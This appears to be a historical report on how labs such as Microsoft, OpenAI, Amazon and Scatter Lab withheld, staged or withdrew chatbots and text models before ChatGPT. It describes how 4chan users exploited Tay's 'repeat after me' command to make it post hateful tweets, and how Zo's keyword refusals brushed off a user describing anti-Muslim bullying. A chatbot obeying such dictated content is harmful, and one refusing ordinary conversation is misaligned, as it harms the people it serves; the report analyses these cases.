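# How AI labs withheld and withdrew chatbots before 2023, and why the caution ended

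## What it means to hold a chatbot back, and how we know about it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary written language. Between 2016 and 2022, several companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta (the parent of Facebook) and OpenAI, withdrew chatbots they had launched or withheld ones they had finished. They mostly cited harms such as abusive replies, invented facts and the risk that propagandists would use the software. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had more than a million users within five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. By the end of March 2023, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had all begun letting outsiders use models they had kept in-house.

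### How developers make a chatbot

Most of these chatbots ran on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a whole word or piece of a word) is. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given "The study found that" might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and smaller shares on thousands of other tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and calculates again, until it produces a token that means "stop".

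Developers train the model by having it predict the next token in real text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so it is about 2.5 if that probability was 8% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model it announced in 2019, this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

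The first stage of training produces a base model, which can only continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a large base model from Meta the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Base models also reproduce what was in their training text, which includes a good deal of abuse and error. Researchers call insulting or hateful output toxicity. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or invented.

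One way to turn a model that continues text into a chatbot is to train it on conversations. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained Google's Meena on social media exchanges, still by next-token prediction. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, first trained Meena's successor on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. They then collected 6,400 conversations between LaMDA and paid crowdworkers, had other crowdworkers rate the replies, and trained the model further on the ratings. They found that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety or accuracy. The extra training improved both, though LaMDA stayed below human level on safety.

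By 2022 OpenAI was using a more general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, with the help of 40 contractors. First the contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how well people would like any given answer. Finally the model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

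The gains were large but partial. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, the hallucination rate fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output dropped by about a quarter when the request asked for a respectful answer, but two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

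Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its replies before users see them. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message, a filter discarded those it scored as unsafe, and the system sent the best of the rest. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes a blunter method, in which the user gets a stock reply whenever the filter flags the model's own.

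### Why open conversation is hard to test

A program that books restaurant tables can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and a patient tester can check most of them, but users can raise any subject with an open-ended chatbot. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, warned that developers may launch such a system without knowing how it will behave on inputs they never tried. Its example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game.

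Abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. If harmful abilities appear in the same way, a lab that tests only a small model could miss what a larger one can do.

Dinan and colleagues sorted chatbot failures into three kinds. A chatbot may produce something offensive unprompted. It may go along with a user's hateful remark, with a reply such as "I agree with you!" that looks harmless out of context. Or it may give advice it isn't qualified to give. In one experiment, a person told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about taking the painkiller OxyContin before a night out, and came away believing that drinking was fine until ten o'clock. Dinan and colleagues wrote automatic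 checks for these failures, but cautioned that such checks can reveal errors and never prove that none remain. Labs also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave before others do, but this can't prove that a model is free of errors either.

A bad chatbot reply is more awkward for a company than a bad search result. A search engine points to other people's pages, but a chatbot answers in its own words inside the company's product, so people naturally take those words as the company's. A former Google researcher told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google did not want the responsibility of giving people single answers.

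Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no standards existed for deploying these models safely. Each lab therefore had to choose its own release threshold, the condition a model had to meet before the public could use it, and labs did not always write their thresholds down.

### Ways of holding a model back

A lab withholds a model when it finishes it but gives the public no access, as Google did with Meena in 2020. It withdraws a model when it ends public access after launch, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016. In a staged release, the lab publishes a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, and watches for harm in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months of 2019. With gated access, the lab allows only approved users or uses, usually through its own servers, as OpenAI did when it first offered GPT-3. A constrained demo is open to the public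 but limits what people can ask or how long they can talk. One example was Google's AI Test Kitchen app, which offered a restricted LaMDA from August 2022.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a finer scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. It treats gating as a separate choice, which a lab can combine with access through its servers or with downloads. Gating is least reliable for downloads, because an approved researcher can pass the files on.

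In practice a lab may do several of these things at once. While OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 from the public, it gave four research organisations access to study it (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, because people may lack the resources or skill to use what a lab has made available. For example, Meta released the files for BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*), but it was far too big for a home computer. Most people could chat with it only on a public web page, which Meta could have closed at any time.

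GPT-2 continued whatever passage a user typed in, and Galactica, which Meta put online in November 2022, generated scientific text. *Galactica* (2022) presents the model as a tool for organising scientific knowledge. Neither was strictly a chatbot, but both belong in this history because of how their developers handled release. OpenAI tried out staged release with GPT-2, and within months others were holding back large models of their own, including the academic team behind GROVER, a similar text generator. Galactica tested whether a large company would keep a language model online while scientists complained about what it made up.

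### The cases in order

Dates in the third column refer to launch or first announcement, except for Claude and GPT-4, where they refer to the end of training.

| Lab | Model | Date | What the lab held back | When that ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tay | 23 March 2016 | The whole chatbot, after less than a day online | Never, apart from an accidental return on 30 March 2016 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | The three larger of four versions | In steps, the last on 5 November 2019 |
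| Google | Meena | January 2020 | The whole chatbot | Never under that name; it became LaMDA |
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | June 2020 | Open access; users had to apply | November 2021 |
| Scatter Lab (South Korea) | Lee Luda | December 2020 | The whole chatbot, from January 2021 | 2022, with a rebuilt version |
| Google | LaMDA | May 2021 | The whole chatbot; from August 2022, everything beyond a constrained demo | March 2023, when Google opened its chatbot Bard |
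| Anthropic | Claude (first version) | Summer 2022 | The whole chatbot | March 2023 for approved customers, July 2023 for the general public |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Nothing; Meta left it up despite criticism | Does not apply |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | August 2022 | The whole model | March 2023 |
| DeepMind (owned by Google's parent) | Sparrow | September 2022 | The whole chatbot | Never under that name |
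| Meta | Galactica | 15 November 2022 | The public demo, from 17 November 2022 | Never; researchers could still ask for the model |

Tay's launch date comes from Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016), and the account of its accidental return comes from Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The date of the last step of the GPT-2 release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

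### Which evidence deserves most weight

This report gives priority to documents from the time (research papers, company announcements and public notices) because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out, and because the documents are usually dated. The dates help check press accounts, which generally say that Galactica was online for three days. Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* puts the launch on 15 November, and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the developers' notice that they had paused the demo, dated 17 November. A little over two days is therefore closer to the truth.

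Such documents are less reliable about motive, because companies write them for an audience. But doubts recorded at the time are still valuable evidence. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, it admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. That admission would be much harder to assess if OpenAI had first made it five years later.

Sworn testimony ranks second. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers can confront them with old emails. But testimony tends to come years after the events, and witnesses answer the questions that matter to the lawsuit, which may not be the ones a historian would ask.

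Press reports that rely on unnamed staff are weaker evidence. Reporters need these sources because they can contradict their employer, but readers can't judge their grudges or loyalties. It helps when someone goes on the record, as former product manager Gaurav Nemade did in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. He said that Google's leaders refused even a limited release of Meena because it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman cited only "various reasons". Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until her disputed departure in 2020, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. Google certainly withheld the chatbot, but its motive is debatable, and more than one of these explanations may be true.

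Executives' later recollections deserve the most suspicion. In January 2023, when much of the industry was talking about ChatGPT, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said that BlenderBot 3 had been boring "because it was made safe". He may well have been right, since Meta had set it to change the subject when a user asked about religion. But his explanation also made a product that few people liked look like evidence of Meta's good conduct. Five months earlier, Shuster and colleagues had reported that BlenderBot 3 beat existing chatbots in human evaluations.

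This order can change with the question. For example, a named former employee with nothing to gain may be a better source on a lab's motives than a press release.

### The models nobody heard of

All of these kinds of evidence cover only models that someone outside the lab heard about. The closed end of Solaiman's scale is for systems that only a select group inside the developer knows to exist, even after training is complete, but the scale itself is based on systems that companies had publicised between 2018 and 2022. If a lab finished a chatbot in 2021, disliked what it saw and told nobody, that chatbot would not appear in a paper or in the table.

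The known cases therefore lean towards labs whose researchers publish, whose staff leave and talk, or that wanted credit for restraint. Google kept Meena secret for years before its researchers described it in January 2020. Some cases are known only from a passing remark. Solaiman and colleagues mention that the company Hugging Face had decided not to release some of its internal language models, and that a student in Munich who had rebuilt GPT-2 changed his mind about publishing it. Secrecy also doesn't prove caution, since a lab may shelve a model because it is dull or costs too much to run.

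Nobody can calculate what share of finished chatbots the labs held back, because there is no count of how many they finished. The available record probably also understates how long labs held them back. A lab that launches a model after keeping it in-house for seven months can describe the delay and give dates, but a lab that never releases one has little reason to mention it, so the longest cases of restraint are the most likely to be missing.

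## 2016 to 2021: Tay, Lee Luda and other chatbots switched off after launch

Withdrawn chatbots are better documented than withheld ones because users saw and saved their bad replies. The best known is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within a day. Microsoft had already been running a similar chatbot in China for almost two years.

### XiaoIce, the success Tay was meant to repeat

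Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce (Chinese for "Little Ice") in May 2014 as a companion that people would talk to for the sake of conversation. By early 2016 it had about 40 million users, by Microsoft's count. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that XiaoIce had made Microsoft wonder whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture, a question it used Tay to test.

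Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, report that the team measured success by the number of users and by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting. XiaoIce averaged 23. They took the average over one to six months so that it wouldn't reward tricks such as repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which may prolong a single chat but doesn't bring people back. The measure doesn't reflect what the conversation is about, so someone who spends an hour coaxing vile replies out of a chatbot raises the average as much as a lonely person who chats for an hour.

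The team did know that some users were abusive. When they designed XiaoIce's character for the messaging app WeChat, they labelled users as "desired" or not, depending on whether their conversations contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desired users were young and female, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl.

XiaoIce was also a less reassuring precedent than Lee suggested. At the 2014 launch, Microsoft released 100,000 copies of the chatbot on WeChat, its main platform. Within days, WeChat's owner, Tencent, had deleted almost all of them, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. To explain the removal, Tencent said that the chatbot could leak people's chat history, and it published screenshots of lewd replies, according to a later article in the same newspaper.

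XiaoIce also avoided some subjects. In November 2016 Microsoft confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics", without saying which. That was eight months after Tay, so it does not show how much filtering was in place when Microsoft drew its lessons from XiaoIce. Either way, XiaoIce's two quiet years in China were weak evidence about what would happen on Twitter. Its users were writing on Chinese platforms, where the authorities restrict what people can say, while Twitter had a known problem with organised harassment.

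### The tests before Tay's launch

In his public apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, on 25 March 2016, Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. He said the team opened Tay to a wider audience once they were comfortable with how people were interacting with it.

That is the closest Microsoft came to stating a release threshold for Tay. Lee did not say how many people took part, whether the tests included red-teaming, or what result would have stopped the launch.

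Tay did have some filtering. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), it had prepared replies on certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. For everything else, Tay relied on what it had learned from anonymised public data and from material that professional comedians wrote for it. Microsoft gave Tay the manner of a 19-year-old American girl and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. The company also advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

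### What users dictated and what Tay composed

Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. Some denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or abused women, including the game designer Zoë Quinn. Tay had several different faults, which people usually summarize by saying that Twitter users taught it to be racist.

The simplest way to control what Tay posted was the command "repeat after me", which let any user dictate a tweet. Users of the message board 4chan had been goading Tay since the first morning, and about six hours later one of them posted instructions for the command there. The Verge (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest had been dictated this way. Those tweets show what some Twitter users wanted to see under Microsoft's name, but very little about how Tay otherwise worked.

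Tay composed other offensive tweets itself. During an unremarkable conversation, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay answered "It was made up", with a clapping emoji. That user may well have been hoping for an offensive answer, but did not dictate it.

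It is harder to establish whether Tay also learned racism from its users during the day. The Verge thought Tay seemed to be picking up some of the abuse, but also found that within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cancer" and said "i love feminism now", so it did not seem to be settling into a view. Showing that Tay had learned would require comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the abuse, and Microsoft has not published such a comparison. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets on 24 March, so outsiders can no longer work out what share of them users had dictated.

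These faults have different remedies. Developers can simply remove a repeat command. They can control learning by having a person review what users teach a chatbot. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, said in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that a human supervisor must approve anything a user teaches one of the company's bots before the bot can use it with everyone else. She said groups from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and had failed. Offensive sentences that a chatbot composes itself are much harder to prevent, because the developer has to anticipate them or build a filter that recognises them.

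Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people, and "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The BBC noted that he did not say what the oversight was. The repeat command fits his description best. But an attack does not explain the reply about Gervais, which Tay could still have given if it had no such command. Critics at the time put more of the blame on Microsoft. The design researcher Caroline Sinders argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, its design is at fault.

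### The condition for Tay's return

Just after midnight on 24 March, Tay tweeted that it needed sleep, and the account stopped posting. Microsoft at first said only that it was "making some adjustments" and that some of Tay's replies reflected how people had been talking to it. The next day, Microsoft apologized and said it would bring Tay back "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with its principles and values.

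Almost any outcome could satisfy the condition, though it sounds strict. Microsoft only had to be confident that it could anticipate malice "better" than it had in March, when it overlooked a command that let strangers write Tay's tweets. Lee named no test, outside judge or date, so nobody outside Microsoft could have told whether the company had met the condition.

On 30 March, six days after the shutdown, Tay came back online and began replying to itself and several other accounts, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that this swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. One tweet described smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private and said that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay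 Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Malicious users played no part in this operating mistake, but it shows that the test version of Tay could still post to the live Twitter account after the first failure.

Microsoft said Tay would stay offline while the company made adjustments. It never announced that it had finished them, and Tay never returned. For years afterwards, people saw Tay as a warning, including staff at Google who were considering the company's own chatbots.

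### Zo, the replacement

In December 2016, nine months after shutting down Tay, Microsoft introduced another English-language chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik. Microsoft announced that Zo used the same technology as XiaoIce and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna, and that it had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". The announcement did not mention Tay. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* quoted a spokeswoman as saying that the company was experimenting "through our continued learning". By then Zo had talked to more than 100,000 people in the United States, and Microsoft reported in the announcement that one conversation had lasted 9 hours and 53 minutes.

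The main safeguard that users could see was Zo's refusal to discuss certain subjects. When Bloomberg's reporter asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo replied that politics was not something to discuss casually. It also refused to talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter, and suggested discussing who invented the first pickle when the reporter asked it to choose a topic.

A writer for Quartz tested the list on and off for more than a year, until July 2018. Zo responded sympathetically when she typed that she sometimes got bullied, and asked what had happened, but when she typed that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but accepted one of going to church on Sunday. If a user persisted, Zo ended the conversation.

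Lee had promised to anticipate malicious intent, but a list of forbidden words cannot do that, because it treats a bullied teenager and a troll the same way if they use the same word. The list also let offensive replies through. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and in its fourth message Zo called the Quran "very violent". Microsoft said nobody had organised an attack this time. BuzzFeed News noted that Zo ran on the same underlying technology as Tay, although Microsoft described Zo's version as more evolved.

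Microsoft kept Zo running. It told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare, that it had taken steps to stop them and that it was pretty happy with Zo's progress. It said it objected to the replies because they would not encourage people to keep chatting. That was a strange reason to object to a slur on a religion, and it was very close to the measure the XiaoIce team used.

Two years later Microsoft closed Zo without any comparable scandal. It ended service on Facebook in July 2019 and on GroupMe by 7 September, according to Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*. Zo and Tay had both made offensive remarks about sensitive subjects, though Tay's were far worse and far more frequent. Tay's remarks were also public tweets that anyone could pass on, while Zo's appeared in private chats, usually to one person at a time. This probably helps explain why Tay lasted less than a day and Zo almost three years.

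### China, 2017: the platform decides

In early August 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots from QQ, its other large messaging service. They were BabyQ, from the Beijing company Turing Robot, and XiaoIce again, under its Chinese name, XiaoBing. Users had posted screenshots in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing said its dream was to go to America. Reuters could not verify another exchange, in which a user cheered the party and the bot called the political system corrupt and useless (Li and Jourdan, 2017, *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*).

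Tencent confirmed the removals but would not say why it made them. Liu wrote in *My China Dream is moving to the United States* that it was unclear whether the company had censored itself or obeyed an order. Turing Robot said it did not know about the removal. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, the services would resume "after improvements".

Reuters soon found both chatbots avoiding political questions, which suggested what improvement might involve. On Turing Robot's website, BabyQ now answered questions about the party with "How about we change the topic". On WeChat, where XiaoBing was still available, it said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. Microsoft had built much the same evasions into Zo in the United States, where it worried about bad publicity.

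Unlike in Tay's case, the platform's owner, Tencent, made the decision to cut off access, as it had in 2014. Neither developer announced that it had reconsidered its product. The threshold was political, and neither Tencent nor the developers had set it out in public.

### The Facebook chatbots that nobody shut down in alarm

The Reuters report on BabyQ also mentioned that Facebook researchers had "pulled chatbots in July after they started developing their own language". The press covered this story widely that week, often suggesting that the researchers had panicked. The story is wrong, but it still appears in lists of AI systems that companies switched off for safety.

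The programs came from a research project on negotiation that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had published in June 2017 as *Deal or No Deal*. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls between them. Each player values the items differently and can't see the other's values, but the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against another copy of itself and adjusted it towards whatever earned more points.

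The odd language came from this practice stage. Points depended on the deal, and the programs earned nothing extra for writing intelligibly. When the researchers let both copies change at once, the two drifted away from human language. The researchers fixed this by freezing one copy, which still imitated people, and letting only the other learn. They also mixed in regular rounds of training on the human conversations. They described all of this as a technical detail in the June paper and made their code and data public, which suggests that the software did not frighten them.

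Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, wrote on 31 July that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible", and that changing the parameters of an experiment is different from shutting down AI. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) debunked the story the next day. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017) pointed out that the programs had never been a feature for Facebook's users, and that Facebook had issued no statement to calm things down. Facebook therefore had no product to withdraw, and it did not withhold the programs either, because it published the work.

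### Amazon and the Alexa Prize

Amazon planned to switch off offensive chatbots. In September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built "socialbots" that could chat with owners of its Alexa speakers. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of the bots at random, without learning which. According to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), the bots first went through a trial with Amazon employees as a safeguard, and the teams received report cards on matters such as how their bots handled profanity. On 8 May 2017 Amazon opened 15 of the bots to the public.

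After that, software monitored the conversations for profane or offensive replies. When it found one, Amazon deactivated the bot and notified the students. They could switch it back on once they had fixed the problem and it had been offline for at least six hours. This rule was much clearer than the one Microsoft gave for Tay, although the students judged whether their own fix was good enough. Amazon could also apply it with little disruption, because customers would hardly notice one bot missing from the 15 anonymous ones in rotation, whereas Microsoft could not suspend Tay without publicly ending its whole experiment.

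Ram and colleagues reported that offensive incidents stayed rare. *Kill your foster parents* (Dastin, 2018), another Reuters report, described some of them. In 2017 one bot told a customer, "Kill your foster parents," and the customer called it "a whole new level of creepy" in a review on Amazon's website. Amazon's investigation found that the bot had quoted a post from the discussion site Reddit without its context. Another bot, built by a team from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland, became nasty after training on Reddit comments. The team steered it away from risky subjects, but it then read a customer the Wikipedia entry on masturbation. A third bot described sex using individually harmless words, which a list of banned words would not catch.

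Three people told Dastin that Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had sometimes personally ordered staff to shut down a bot. One of them said Bezos had also approved using customers as test subjects, and that Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders because it wanted Alexa to learn faster. The accounts are anonymous, and Amazon declined to discuss specific incidents. But the accounts fit the published rules, which set out what happens when a bot offends people.

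### Lee Luda and the law

Embarrassment was the main penalty in all the cases so far. The South Korean company Scatter Lab also faced a regulator and, later, a court.

In December 2020 Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student, on Facebook Messenger. Hundreds of thousands of people tried it within weeks. Some tried to have sexual conversations with it, and others posted screenshots of its hateful replies about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Users also noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab apologised, said it had tried to prevent hateful language during six months of trials, and suspended the service in January 2021.

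Lee Luda revealed names and addresses because of how Scatter Lab had built it. The company also ran two apps, Textat and Science of Love, where people submitted their private conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, for an analysis of their relationships. Scatter Lab trained Lee Luda on these conversations, and the chatbot drew its replies from a store of messages that real people had written. If the company's software failed to strip a name or an address from a message, the chatbot could send that message word for word to a stranger, and a better hate speech filter would not have prevented this.

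In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then a little over 90,000 US dollars. The company had relied on a mention of "new service development" in its apps' privacy policies. The commission decided that users had not agreed to anything like Lee Luda by logging in, because they could not have foreseen it from that phrase, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (Iruda is another spelling of Luda). The commission also found that Scatter Lab had processed the data of children under 14 without a guardian's consent, handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left.

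Scatter Lab relaunched a rebuilt Lee Luda in 2022, but the case over the first one continued. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of users who had sued. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* summarises the decision. The court found that the company had used about 9.4 billion lines of chat from around 600,000 people without clear and meaningful consent. It rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that the training counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. The court awarded the affected plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported that the company had appealed by mid-July.

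The law alone does not explain Scatter Lab's caution. The company suspended the chatbot during the outcry, about three months before it was fined. The fine was also small, at about 172 won (less than 20 US cents) for each person whose messages the company had used. It was for violations involving personal data, and the reported findings do not show that Scatter Lab broke any rule by launching a chatbot that insulted minorities.

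The legal cases also meant that switching a chatbot off no longer closed the matter. Microsoft could end the Tay affair by taking Tay offline, because the complaint was about what it was posting. The Korean commission objected to what Scatter Lab had done before launch, which remained unlawful even after Lee Luda was switched off.

Korean investigators could also demand facts that Microsoft never had to give. Microsoft described Tay's training material only as "public data" and never explained the vulnerability. In the Korean case, the numbers of users and messages are on the public record, as are the failures to delete those messages. Other developers can check their own practices against this record.

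The damages could also matter if the award survives the appeal. Only people who sue can collect, but if all 600,000 people received the minimum of 100,000 won, the total would be 60 billion won, about 580 times the fine. A company planning to train a chatbot on private messages has to consider that possible liability before launch, and can estimate it much more easily than the harm from bad publicity.

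### The threshold these cases share

Microsoft, Amazon and Scatter Lab all tested their chatbots before launch. They went ahead when the people running the tests were satisfied, and left the public to find any remaining problems. This method is weak partly because a small trial can miss rare malicious users. If one user in a thousand tries to make a chatbot say something vile, a trial with 100 people has about a 90% chance of including no such user. An audience of 200,000, roughly the size of Tay's following, would include about 200, and only one of them has to find a trick like "repeat after me" and post it where the others will see it. Amazon's employees were perhaps even less likely to try, since they were testing their own employer's product.

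Companies usually withdrew chatbots after their replies drew publicity. Tay and Lee Luda went offline once screenshots of their replies had spread widely, and Tencent acted on BabyQ after posts about it had spread online. Zo's remark about the Quran reached one reporter, and Microsoft left Zo running. Amazon was a partial exception because it monitored conversations itself and could remove a bot before anyone complained, but Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for Alexa, told Reuters at the end of 2018 that "we are mostly reacting at this stage".

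## 2019 to 2021: OpenAI and Microsoft release text models in stages and by permission

In 2019 OpenAI held back most of GPT-2 before anyone outside the company had misused it, whereas the companies behind Tay and Lee Luda reacted after users had found the faults.

### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and would not release it. The model could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI wrote that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, but that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The researchers had also trained a copy further on Amazon reviews so that they could generate reviews with a chosen star rating.

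OpenAI listed four malicious uses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information). The company worried about what strangers might do with the model on their own computers, where it could not see or stop them, whereas Microsoft's trouble with Tay had been what its own chatbot said in public.

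OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version, with a research paper and the code for generating text. It kept back the training text, the training code and the three larger versions. It set no conditions for releasing the larger versions, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model, but argued that its approach would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

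### Four sizes in nine months

Solaiman and colleagues list these steps in OpenAI's report on the release. The exact date of the last step comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
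| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report and a detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In November OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". That was a little generous, because the February announcement did not promise that any larger version would follow. OpenAI began to speak of staged release only in May, when it revised its stance, according to MIT Technology Review. By then it thought many others could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, which it considered much less risky than the largest.

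### The search for misuse

To find out whether anyone was abusing the smaller models, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they were doing so less by mid-May, and they showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues found a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear evidence that anyone was sharing malicious code.

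They admitted that this monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public. They also thought these groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and they knew that several governments had experimented with it. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. The monitoring therefore gave good evidence about amateurs and spammers but very weak evidence about state disinformation, a large part of the original worry.

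Four outside institutions studied the larger models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found articles from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real Times articles.

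Picking the best samples by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automated process. People scored the text out of 10, giving the 355-million version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. But comparing each size only with the one before can make every release look like a small step. OpenAI had itself published the 774-million version in August, and measured against the May release, the full model's gain was 0.84 points instead of 0.19.

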